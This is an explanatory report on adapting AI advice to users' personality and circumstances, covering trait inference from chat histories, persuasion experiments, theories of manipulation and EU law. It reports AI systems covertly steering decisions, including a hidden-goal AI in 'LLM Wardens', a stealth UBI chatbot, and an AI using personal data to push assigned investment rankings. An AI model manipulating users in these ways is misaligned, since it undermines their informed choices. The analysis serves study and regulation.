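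Nobody seems to have tried the same thing with reliance, starting some users with a trait-based design and others with the best single design, then adapting both to behaviour. The two versions would soon become almost the same, so any benefit from the trait-based start would have to show up in the first few decisions. A trait score might be more useful between sessions. Swaroop and colleagues observed people for only 20 minutes, so nobody knows whether someone who overrelies on an AI will do so again days later, or with a different AI. If behaviour doesn't carry over, a system would have to start again each time, and even a weak guess based on traits would be useful more often.

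## Can a profile of a user's traits be used to steer them?

A designer who knows what makes each user accept advice can help them decide well or simply get them to agree more often. The difference lies in what the designer rewards. Take Dr Costa from the earlier examples, and suppose her profile suggests that she worries about missing a serious disease. The designer has two new explanations to try on people like her. One sets out the evidence for and against the diagnosis, and the other dwells on what could happen to the patient if she ignores it. The invented results are:

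| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions | Advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual screen | 60 | 5 | 75 | 65 |
| Balanced explanation | 68 | 4 | 84 | 72 |
| Worrying explanation | 76 | 17 | 79 | 93 |

Given the same profile and data, a designer who rewards correct decisions would choose the balanced explanation, while one who rewards acceptance would choose the worrying one. Costa is more accurate with the worrying explanation than with her usual screen, so a company that checked only her accuracy before and after might be pleased with the change, even though she now accepts 85% of the wrong advice.

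Let a be the share of the AI's advice that is right, and let H and F again be the shares of right and wrong advice that a person accepts. For yes-or-no decisions,

Correct decisions = aH + (1 − a)(1 − F)

Advice accepted = aH + (1 − a)F

The two formulas differ only in how they count wrong advice. As the AI becomes more accurate, the two goals conflict less often, and it becomes harder to tell from the results which one the designer chose.

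The systems described earlier could be used to steer users with very little change. The reinforcement-learning system that helped people choose exercises got a reward of 1 for each correct answer. If it got that reward for each accepted recommendation instead, it would learn which kind of help makes each type of user agree. A salesperson could also take the rule that adapts to reported trust and keep only the half that presents arguments for the AI's answer when trust is low.

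Steering is also easier than calibration because it only requires lowering a person's threshold for accepting advice, not improving their ability to tell good advice from bad. A company can log acceptance immediately, but the right answer may take months to emerge or may not exist, as with a choice between two reasonable investments. The company could therefore end up rewarding acceptance simply because it is easier to measure.

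### Profiles without a questionnaire

Few people would take a personality test to help a company persuade them, but many tell chatbots a lot about themselves. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained a small language model to sort people into three levels on each of the Big Five personality traits. *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the model was right up to 61% of the time. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time if the three levels were equally common. The model did best on agreeableness and emotional stability, did poorly on conscientiousness, and improved with longer chat histories.

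General-purpose models can also assess personality without special training. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) used seven commercial models to score people's Big Five traits from video diaries or spoken streams of thought. The scores matched people's own questionnaire answers at least as well as established benchmarks, such as the usual agreement between self-ratings and other people's ratings. Averaging the seven models' scores gave the closest match. The University of Michigan's press release about the study, *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell*, gives a sample of more than 160 people. It says that the AI often outdid friends and family, but also that the researchers did not test this directly.

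Other results are much weaker. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested three models on transcripts of 518 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences. No model's scores for any trait correlated above 0.25 with people's own questionnaire answers. Part of the problem was that the questionnaire had only two items per trait. If half the variation in its scores was noise, the correlation with the underlying trait could have been about 0.35, which is still low. A model that read the same transcripts three times gave nearly the same scores each time, so a profile can be consistent without being accurate.

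Asking the right questions may help a chatbot measure users' traits. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot held 20 short conversations with each participant on topics chosen to bring out their traits, such as how they had handled a recent mistake. The resulting scores correlated with those from a 50-item questionnaire, with correlations ranging from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. Only 33 people took part, so these correlations are imprecise.

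By the formula for sorting errors used earlier, a correlation of 0.25 would put 58% of people on the correct side of the median, and a correlation of 0.58 would put 70% there. That accuracy is poor for judging one person but could be somewhat useful to someone sending messages to millions. None of these studies inferred trust in technology or Need for Cognition. The nearest item in the interview study, "is generally trusting", was one of the better-predicted items, but no item's correlation exceeded 0.27.

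Models can also guess people's demographics, with uneven results. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), researchers took the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, removed messages in which users had stated their age, gender or country, and had a language model guess these from the rest. It misclassified half of the women as men and about half of the Pakistani users as being from elsewhere, often the US or UK. It didn't correctly identify any user aged 45 or over.

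An assistant often doesn't need to guess users' traits because it can store what they have told it. OpenAI has expanded ChatGPT's memory several times since 2024, and wants it to carry details and preferences between conversations and update them over time. Gangwar (2026) reports in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* that the latest version went to paying users in the US in June 2026, with free users to follow. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) examined the memories of users in the same four countries and found that ChatGPT had created over 95% of the entries without an explicit request and tended to record passing symptoms as permanent diagnoses.

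Some of the memories an AI system stores about a user are psychological. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) gives the example of an entry recording that a user fears failure, particularly in major career decisions. Someone who wanted to steer that user would probably find this more useful than a neuroticism score.

### An adviser that knew its users' circumstances

ChatGPT also asks users whether they like its "personality" and adapts its style to their answers. Since June 2026, it has let them connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories". In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) tested whether these two kinds of personalisation, of style and content, change people's decisions.

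They recruited 240 Americans who had invested in stocks, and asked them to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. The companies were real, but participants knew them only as A, B and C. Each came with market data, an argument for investing and an argument against. Participants then discussed their ranking with an AI for up to ten minutes and ranked the companies again.

The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, regardless of what the participant thought. It always followed the same six steps, from presenting its ranking to comparing the companies and summing up, and it used only the facts on the participant's screen. The researchers varied two things independently:

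- **Style:** for half the participants, the AI adapted its tone, hedging, punctuation and length of reply to their Big Five scores. An extraverted person, for instance, got exclamation marks and emojis. The others got plain, flat sentences.
- **Framing:** for half the participants, every reply connected the argument to their lives, using their age, gender, ethnicity, education, job, location, income, household and values. The AI might say "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". The others got the same argument without these connections.

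Personal framing raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. The published totals give the share in each of the four groups of 60:

| | Plain style | Style matched to personality |
|---|---|---|
| No personal framing | 27% | 43% |
| Personal framing | 55% | 63% |

Personal framing also moved people towards the AI's ranking. The researchers measured the distance between two rankings as the total number of places the companies would have to move for the rankings to match. People closed about 56% of the average initial distance between their ranking and the AI's with personal framing, and about 37% without it. Personal framing roughly doubled the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38).

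Matching the AI's style to users' personality did not reliably change their decisions. More people changed their ranking when the style matched, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.35). People who got the matched style also moved no closer to the AI's ranking than people who got the plain style.

Personal framing had no detectable effect on how participants rated the AI's trustworthiness, intelligence, likeability, correctness or answer quality, or on whether they would use it again. They did notice the tailoring, and they felt more influenced by the AI (5.20 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.46). A company that surveyed only users' trust and satisfaction would therefore have missed the effect on their decisions.

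The profile that worked consisted of demographics and values, with no personality scores. Rahman and colleagues used the two together, so they can't tell which mattered. Values are psychological, so the result doesn't rule out every kind of psychological profile. But most of the information was the sort of thing people mention in passing to an assistant that remembers it.

In this experiment, the AI used facts about participants' lives to persuade them rather than to help them choose. It had to argue for whichever of the six possible investment rankings it was assigned, whether or not that ranking suited the participant. Participants who changed their minds might still have been right to do so, since a person's age or income can be a good reason to prefer one investment to another.

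The effect of personal framing may be weaker than the rankings suggest. Participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each company, from 0 to 100. With or without personal framing, the AI raised the rating of its top choice by about 27 points relative to its bottom choice. Perhaps the framing mostly reordered companies that people already considered about equally good. Participants had no money at stake, and the researchers measured the change only right after the conversation.

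The experiment also doesn't fairly compare personality with circumstances. Participants noticed the personal framing far more than the matched style. The AI used personality only to decide how to talk, not which arguments to make. It could have told an anxious person about a company's stability, or a highly open one about its new research, but the experiment didn't test such messages.

### The dispute over psychological targeting

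Psychological targeting matches the content of a message to a person's traits. Its best-known test is a set of Facebook advertising experiments that Matz and colleagues published in 2017. They wrote different ads for people high and low in extraversion or openness, and used the pages people had liked to choose who saw each ad. Matched ads drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, describe the changes in behaviour as substantial.

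The main criticism (Eckles, Gordon and Johnson, 2018) is that the researchers did not control who saw which ad. They chose an audience for each ad, but Facebook's software, which favours people who seem likely to respond, chose who in that audience saw it. People who saw a matched ad may therefore have differed from those who saw a mismatched one, which could explain some or all of the result.

Purchases were also rare. In the experiment that counted them, the ads reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases. If half of those people saw matched ads and bought 50% more often than the rest, matched ads led to about 50 more purchases per million people than mismatched ads did. This comparison also doesn't show that matched ads would do better than the best single ad shown to everyone.

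In 2024, Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT write messages to suit people's personality, political orientation or moral values. According to Meguellati and colleagues' summary of the four studies, these messages did better than non-personalised ones. Telling people that an AI had tailored the message to them did not remove the effect. But this research largely concerns how persuasive people find a message, which *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) distinguishes from whether their attitudes change. It cites experiments on charitable giving in which the personality an AI expressed affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently affect their decisions to donate.

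Salvi and colleagues (2025) did measure changes of opinion. People debated a topic online with either another person or GPT-4, and in some debates GPT-4 had demographic information about its opponent. With that information, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters in about two-thirds of the debates that had a clear winner, but it was not reliably more persuasive without it. This suggests that the profile helped, though finding a significant advantage only with the profile doesn't show that the two conditions differ significantly from each other. The profile again contained demographics, not personality traits.

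Research on political messages has found much smaller effects from personalisation. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write each person a single message based on their demographic and political details. On average, these messages were no more persuasive than untargeted ones. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) then studied political conversations with AI. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), they personalised the arguments by instructing the model, fine-tuning it or training it with personalised rewards. Personalisation had a small effect compared with changing the model's size, its later training or the rhetorical strategy it followed.

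Results from 2026 are also mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of AI-written appeals for donations. Personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in the second study but not in the first. In both studies, appeals personalised for the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones, so a persuader could lose donations by relying on inaccurate profiles, such as those from a model that misclassifies half of the women as men.

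In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people in a fictional scenario heard an AI argue against experts' recommendations. The researchers varied how far the AI tailored its case to the participant and how warmly it spoke. Some of these cues changed how persuasive the AI was, but the cues had no detectable effect on whether people relied on it. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), an AI with a hidden goal often steered people's decisions, but information about their Big Five scores and knowledge of the subject did not significantly help it.

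The experiments disagree partly because they tested different things:

| Experiment | What the profile contained | Compared with | Did the profile help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, 2017 | Extraversion or openness | Mismatched ads | Yes, but without full random assignment |
| Matz and colleagues, 2024 | Personality, politics or moral values | Non-personalised messages | Yes, largely in how persuasive people found them |
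| Salvi and colleagues, 2025 | Demographics | Human debaters | Probably |
| Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024 | Demographics and politics | Untargeted messages | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Demographics or initial attitudes | Unpersonalised AI | A little |
| Rahman and colleagues, framing | Demographics and values | The same argument without the profile | Yes, for rankings |
| Rahman and colleagues, style | Big Five | Plain style | Not reliably |

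The evidence for matching messages to personality relies most on weaker tests, which compare matched ads with mismatched ones or measure how people rate the messages. The political studies compared targeted messages with good untargeted ones and found that targeting added little or nothing. This fits the earlier calculations, in which tailoring easily beat mismatched designs but the best single design was hard to beat.

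The main exception is the stock experiment, where personal framing beat the same argument without a profile. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the kind of decision may matter. Someone's income and stage of life are relevant to how they should invest, so mentioning them can sound like a reason, but they are less relevant to whether a political claim is true. The experiment also didn't test a generic argument with vivid examples, which might have done nearly as well as the personal one.

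Tailoring can also work for good ends. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 57 studies in which printed health advice changed people's behaviour more when it suited their demographics, habits and psychological characteristics. They also cite research in which conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted two months. The AI responded to the reasons people gave for their belief, which a personality test would not have revealed.

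### How large is the risk from trait profiles?

The added risk from knowing someone's personality looks small so far. An invented example shows why. Suppose a campaign has two versions of an appeal, each of which wins over 11% of the people it suits and 9% of the rest, and that each version suits half the population. Sending them out at random wins over 10%. If the campaign infers personality from text with a correlation of 0.25 and so sorts 58% of people correctly, it wins over

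0.58 × 11% + 0.42 × 9% = 10.16%

In a population of a million, that is 1,600 extra people. With a correlation of 0.58, it would be about 4,000. A risk that is tiny for each individual could therefore still matter in a close election, which is why Cögendez and colleagues worry about large-scale disinformation. But if the campaign improved both versions by 0.2 percentage points, it would gain 2,000 people without profiling anyone.

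Language models seem to make that kind of general improvement easily. Meguellati and colleagues had 400 people compare ads that AI and human experts had written for readers high in openness or neuroticism, and people chose the AI's ads 51% of the time. In a second study, 800 people compared ads that used general appeals, such as authority or popularity, and chose the AI's ads 59% of the time. The AI had an advantage over human writers only when the ads weren't tailored to personality, but neither study compared tailored ads with generic ones.

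AI can also be persuasive without a profile. *Personalized to Persuade* suggests that people are more likely to be persuaded by an AI than by an expert, even when the AI doesn't tailor its case to them. In the stock experiment, 27% of people changed their ranking after talking to an AI that used neither kind of personalisation. AI persuasion doesn't always work, though. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had a chatbot covertly argue for or against a universal basic income when conversations gave it an opening. People's views changed little over the eight weeks, and those who gave the chatbot more openings did not shift more.

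There are two reasons not to dismiss trait profiles. First, password nudges worked better when researchers matched them to people's decision-making style. Such traits are more directly related to the decision than the Big Five are, and nobody seems to have tried using trust propensity or Need for Cognition to make people accept wrong advice from an AI. Second, there is still little evidence. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation.

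A more serious possibility is that a system could learn from each person's responses how to persuade them. Behaviour is a more direct guide to reliance than traits are when the aim is calibration, and probably also when the aim is persuasion. Modiste, the tool that learns which kind of help prevents each person's errors, could instead learn which kind gets each person to agree. It would no longer need the right answers, so it could learn from every decision immediately. The stock experiment gave its AI a fixed profile and ten minutes with each person. An assistant that remembers years of conversations would have far more to learn from, and no published experiment appears to have tested how persuasive it could become.

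## What separates tailored help from manipulation, and what does the law require?

A designer who rewards correct decisions instead of acceptance is more likely to help people, but may still influence them without telling them. Three invented cases from Adler and Brandt's clinic show what is in dispute:

- **Hidden pause:** The "accept" button stays inactive for ten seconds for doctors with high trust-propensity scores, including Adler. Nobody tells them, and Adler assumes the software is slow.
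- **Disclosed pause:** Adler gets the same pause, with a note saying that the clinic adds it for high scorers because they may accept advice too readily. He can switch it off.
- **Warmer explanation:** Brandt and other sceptical doctors see friendlier, more reassuring explanations with no extra evidence. The company that sells the AI chose the wording because it raises acceptance.

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and their accounts give different verdicts on these cases:

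| What makes influence manipulative | Hidden pause | Disclosed pause | Warmer explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is hidden and exploits a weakness | Hidden, but corrects the weakness | No | Yes, unless Brandt can easily find out |
| The influencer doesn't care whether it reveals good reasons | Depends on why the designer chose it | Probably not | Yes, even if disclosed |
| It bypasses reasoning completely | No | No | No |
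| It works by causing a mistake | Only if the screen gives a false reason for the delay | No | Yes, if Brandt becomes surer than the evidence warrants |
| It puts pressure on people | Slightly | Hardly, because Adler can switch it off | No |

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Covertness separates manipulation from persuasion, which openly offers reasons, and from coercion, which openly removes options.

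The hidden pause is a hard case for this definition. Susser and colleagues don't consider nutrition labels manipulative, because labels encourage people to slow down and think. They suspect that putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is manipulative, because it relies on a bias that customers don't notice. The pause is hidden too, but it encourages people to think, as a label does. It isn't manipulation by the strict definition, because the designer is trying to correct Adler's weakness, not exploit it.

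In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In one of his examples, a father repeatedly tells his daughter how frightened her parents will be if she visits New York. She sees that he is trying to make her feel guilty but cancels the trip anyway. Klenk also objects that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would stop being manipulation once the victim saw through it, even if the manipulator did nothing differently. Under that definition, governments might teach users to spot tricks instead of stopping companies from using them.

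Susser and colleagues argue that people who know about an influence can take it into account. But awareness isn't always enough. In the investment experiment, participants felt more influenced when the AI used facts about their lives, yet more of them changed their rankings.

### Indifference to good reasons

Klenk considers influence manipulative when someone tries to get a person to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method reveals any reasons for it. He first called this carelessness. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he explains that he now prefers "indifference", because "careless" suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many are clever schemers.

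The warmer explanation is manipulative by this standard, because the company would have chosen the wording whether or not it helped Brandt see why a diagnosis was right. It is still manipulative if the diagnosis is right, or if the company tells him what it is doing.

Whether the hidden pause manipulates Adler depends on why the designer chose it. It is manipulation if the designer cares only that the pause makes trusting doctors accept the AI's advice less often, and would use it even if they spent the ten seconds checking their phones, but not if the designer chose it because doctors use the time to look at the scan again. Klenk doesn't think manipulation is always wrong, and suspects that it is often permissible, for instance when parents influence young children.

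Klenk's account is useful for judging tailored interfaces because a company's records may show its aims. A company that trained software to maximise acceptance, or tested several explanations and kept the one people accepted most, was probably indifferent to whether users saw good reasons.

### Mistakes and pressure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes several other accounts, including one that says manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this account covers little except hypnosis and subliminal messages, so it misses all three cases. A looser reading covers any influence that isn't a rational argument, including dressing smartly for a job interview.

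Robert Noggle argues, more helpfully, that manipulation works by causing a mistake, such as a false belief, an unjustified emotion or a failure of will. The warmer explanation is manipulative by this definition if it makes Brandt more confident than the evidence warrants. A pause usually isn't, but it would be if the screen said "analysing image" after the AI had already finished. Two of the experiments on friction used messages of this kind to explain a delay that the researchers had added.

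Some philosophers also count pressure that falls short of coercion, such as nagging, as manipulation. The pause could exert this kind of pressure if it delays only the "accept" button, because a busy doctor can then save ten seconds by rejecting the advice. Delaying both buttons would give Adler the same time to think without making rejection the easier choice.

Other philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation can cover every case. Anne Barnhill suggests identifying the feature that makes an influence seem manipulative and asking whether that feature is a problem. Designers can use this approach to avoid secrecy, false messages and one-sided delays without first agreeing on a definition.

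### Objections to well-meant tailoring

**Paternalism.** Susser and colleagues think manipulation does some harm even when it benefits someone, because that person no longer understands their own reasons for acting. Adler might believe he has become more careful, then go back to accepting all of the AI's advice when he moves to a hospital whose software has no pause. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their article, argues that researchers need to test empirically whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. To test the pause, researchers could remove it after a few months and see whether Adler still checks the AI's advice.

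The charge of paternalism is weaker when other people are at risk. The pause mainly protects Adler's patients, so the clinic can defend it as it would a surgical checklist. An app that slows down an investor who is risking only their own money is harder to defend.

Defenders of nudges also point out that every screen influences people somehow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the example of a man on a crowded subway train. He is bound to bump into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to push a rival for a job out of the door. Similarly, the delays found in all software don't justify secretly adding one for Adler. If the disclosed pause works as well, the clinic has little reason to hide it.

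Some researchers discussed earlier recommend withholding explanations from people with certain traits, such as high neuroticism. Those people would find it harder to question the AI's advice or learn from it. Designers can avoid much of this problem by tailoring only what users see first and letting everyone open the full version. But people who dislike effort may rarely open it, so designers should still check what each group reads.

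**Stereotyping.** A noisy score flags many people unfairly, especially when the problem is uncommon. Suppose 20 of a clinic's 100 doctors overrely on the AI, and a questionnaire classifies 60% of each group correctly. It flags 12 of those 20 but also 32 of the other 80, so nearly three-quarters of the 44 flagged doctors don't have the problem. A short pause does them little harm, but a note in their personnel files might do more. If scores also differ by age or education, the clinic may unintentionally treat people differently on those grounds.

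The clinic could let doctors see and challenge their scores, and could replace the scores with evidence of how each doctor uses the system. It should also limit what a score can affect, because a questionnaire accurate enough to choose a default screen may be far too inaccurate to judge someone's competence.

**Deliberately wrong advice.** Test questions with planted errors can identify overreliance more directly than a personality score, but they require the system to deceive its users. A planted error could also harm a patient, and doctors who discover one may start to distrust good advice. The clinic can reduce these problems by using invented patients, correcting each error immediately and asking doctors in advance to agree to occasional tests. Doctors who know that any case could be a test might be more careful with all of them, which would make the tests less accurate but could be good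 for patients.

Consent is less reassuring when an employer asks for it, because a doctor may worry about the consequences of refusing. A clinic that relies on consent should offer a real alternative, such as a standard screen, and keep the scores away from managers.

### The AI Act's bans

The EU's AI Act bans two practices that resemble manipulative tailoring. Article 5(1)(a) concerns AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Such a system is illegal only if it meets all of these conditions:

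- It aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It thereby causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The harm can be to someone else, such as a doctor's patient.

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort behaviour, or are meant to, in a way that is likely to cause significant harm. The provision doesn't mention personality or readiness to trust machines.

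The 2025 *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* confirm that Article 5(1)(b) doesn't cover vulnerable groups other than those it lists, so it doesn't protect people merely because they are lonely, for example. But a company that exploits such a weakness can still break Article 5(1)(a), and the Commission's examples of manipulative techniques include highly persuasive messages tailored to someone's personal data.

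The Commission's view of manipulation combines parts of the philosophical accounts. It describes manipulation as covert in most cases, which is close to Susser and colleagues' view, but it also includes techniques that people notice and can't resist. A company doesn't need to have intended the manipulation. A system might learn manipulative techniques during training, for instance because they earn good ratings from people. A company that rewarded its AI for getting users to accept its advice therefore couldn't excuse any resulting manipulation just by saying that nobody had planned it.

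The hidden pause probably doesn't break either ban, because it is unlikely to cause significant harm unless it delays urgent treatment. The Commission says the bans don't cover a similar example, a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, even if it causes some temporary discomfort. The disclosed pause is even less likely to break them, since Adler knows about it and can turn it off.

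Whether the warmer explanation is legal depends more on how much harm it could do. In a music app, it would almost certainly do too little to fall under the ban. In a diagnostic tool, it could lead Brandt to accept a wrong diagnosis that seriously harms a patient. But regulators would also have to find that the warmer wording appreciably impaired his ability to make an informed decision, and a small rise in acceptance might not be enough to show that. If the company used similar wording on elderly patients to exploit their reduced cognitive capacity, Article 5(1)(b) might apply, and that ban doesn't require an impaired ability to make an informed decision.

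How a company measures trust also matters legally, because the Act separately restricts AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A clinic that tried to detect anxiety from doctors' faces or voices would therefore face legal questions that it wouldn't face if it used a questionnaire.

These bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, states on its page *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding and that authorities must assess each case individually. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, authorities have been able to enforce the bans since August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

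The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The amendment adds two bans to Article 5, which apply from 2 December 2026 (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026). The bans cover AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material (Cuatrecasas, *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*), so they don't affect tailoring to personality.

Another part of the Act, Article 14, supports the aim of Adler's pause. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, which include many medical ones, so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. The 2026 amendment extended the deadlines for complying with the high-risk rules, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

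### Data protection and consumer law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits trait profiles more directly than the AI Act does. The GDPR defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their behaviour, reliability or preferences. Using Adler's trust score to choose which screen he sees fits this definition.

The clinic may profile doctors if it has a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on them. European data-protection authorities doubt that employees can usually consent freely, so the clinic may need a basis other than consent. It must tell Adler why it is using his data, collect no more than it needs and keep the data accurate. He can ask to see his score and have errors corrected. If the clinic relies on a legitimate interest, he can also object to the profiling.

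The disclosed pause is much easier to reconcile with the GDPR than the hidden one. The clinic might not have to announce every delay, but it would have to tell doctors that it uses their scores to adapt the software. If doctors answered the questionnaire to help reduce errors, the company probably can't use their answers to tailor a warmer explanation meant to increase sales or acceptance, because the GDPR generally bars reusing personal data for an incompatible purpose.

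Article 22 of the GDPR sets stricter limits on decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. A ten-second pause is unlikely to count, but automatically ending Adler's contract because of his score would. The GDPR also gives extra protection to health data, which would include an anxiety disorder that a system inferred from someone's answers, although personality itself isn't a protected category.

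Consumer law can apply when the harm is too small for the AI Act. The European Commission points out that the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices don't require significant harm. An investment app that used misleading reassurance to get sceptical customers to buy could therefore break those rules even if each customer lost little. Brandt wouldn't have this protection, because he uses the clinic's software as a professional. The Digital Services Act also bans deceptive designs on online platforms.

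Some of these rules may change. A separate proposal would amend the GDPR, but Addleshaw Goddard reported on 1 July 2026 that it still had to go through the legislative process. The Commission also plans a Digital Fairness Act to address problems such as manipulative design and unfair personalisation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Act has not yet been published.

### Disclosure, local profiles and user controls

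Telling people about tailoring respects their right to know, but it does little to protect them from influence. Susser and colleagues argue that people need to know who is influencing them, how and why, and that a simple notice isn't enough. Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that tailored messages still influenced people when the tailoring was disclosed.

If people still respond to influence that they know about, a label won't reliably stop manipulation, but helpful tailoring such as Adler's pause may work just as well when the clinic explains it. The evidence that they do comes from persuasive messages, though, and no published experiment appears to have compared a hidden pause with a disclosed one.

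Storing a profile only on the user's device makes it harder for an employer to misuse or a company to sell. Local storage doesn't prevent manipulation, because software on the device can still use the profile to choose a warmer explanation. It can also make manipulation harder to detect, since outsiders can't see which users got which version. To help outsiders check, the device could report totals for each group instead of individual scores.

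Letting users choose their own settings removes the need to profile them. Adler could turn on a pause before difficult cases, and Brandt could ask to see more evidence. But the people who most need a pause may be the first to switch it off, just as most of the students in Bahel and colleagues' study dismissed the box that asked them to keep reading. A reasonable compromise is to let doctors turn off the pause for routine cases but require it for everyone, whatever their personality, when a mistake could be fatal.

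### Auditing both kinds of error

None of these safeguards shows whether tailoring helps. To test that, auditors would randomly assign people with similar trait scores to the tailored version or the best single design, then compare how much correct and incorrect advice they accept. The tailored version should lead trusting users to accept less incorrect advice but no less correct advice. Someone like Brandt, who already rejects everything, should accept more correct advice with it, without also accepting more incorrect advice.

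The warmer explanation would fail this audit if it made Brandt accept more of both. A pause would also fail if it only made Adler suspicious.

The harder part is showing that a pause doesn't make doctors reject good advice. Suppose trusting doctors accept 60% of wrong advice and 85% of right advice with the best single design. The auditor wants to detect a fall in the first figure to 50%, and to rule out a fall of more than 3 points in the second. For an 80% chance of success at the usual 95% confidence level, the number of decisions needed in each group is about

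Wrong advice: 7.84 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 384

Right advice: 7.84 × (2 × 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 2,221

The second calculation assumes that the pause has no effect on acceptance of right advice. If each doctor makes 50 decisions and the AI is right in 40 of them, about 56 doctors per group would be enough for both tests if decisions by the same doctor were independent. Decisions by the same doctor tend to be alike, however, so the audit needs more doctors. If a tenth of the variation in acceptance comes from differences between doctors, it needs about 73 per group to test wrong advice and 270 to test right advice. A smaller audit might find that the pause prevents errors but fail to detect whether it also makes doctors reject correct diagnoses.

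The auditor also needs to know which advice was right. Past cases with confirmed diagnoses would provide this without putting patients at risk, though doctors may behave differently when they know a case isn't live. The audit should report results separately for groups such as older and younger doctors, since a good average can hide harm to one group. The auditor should also check what the clinic told its doctors, because a hidden pause and a disclosed one could produce the same results.
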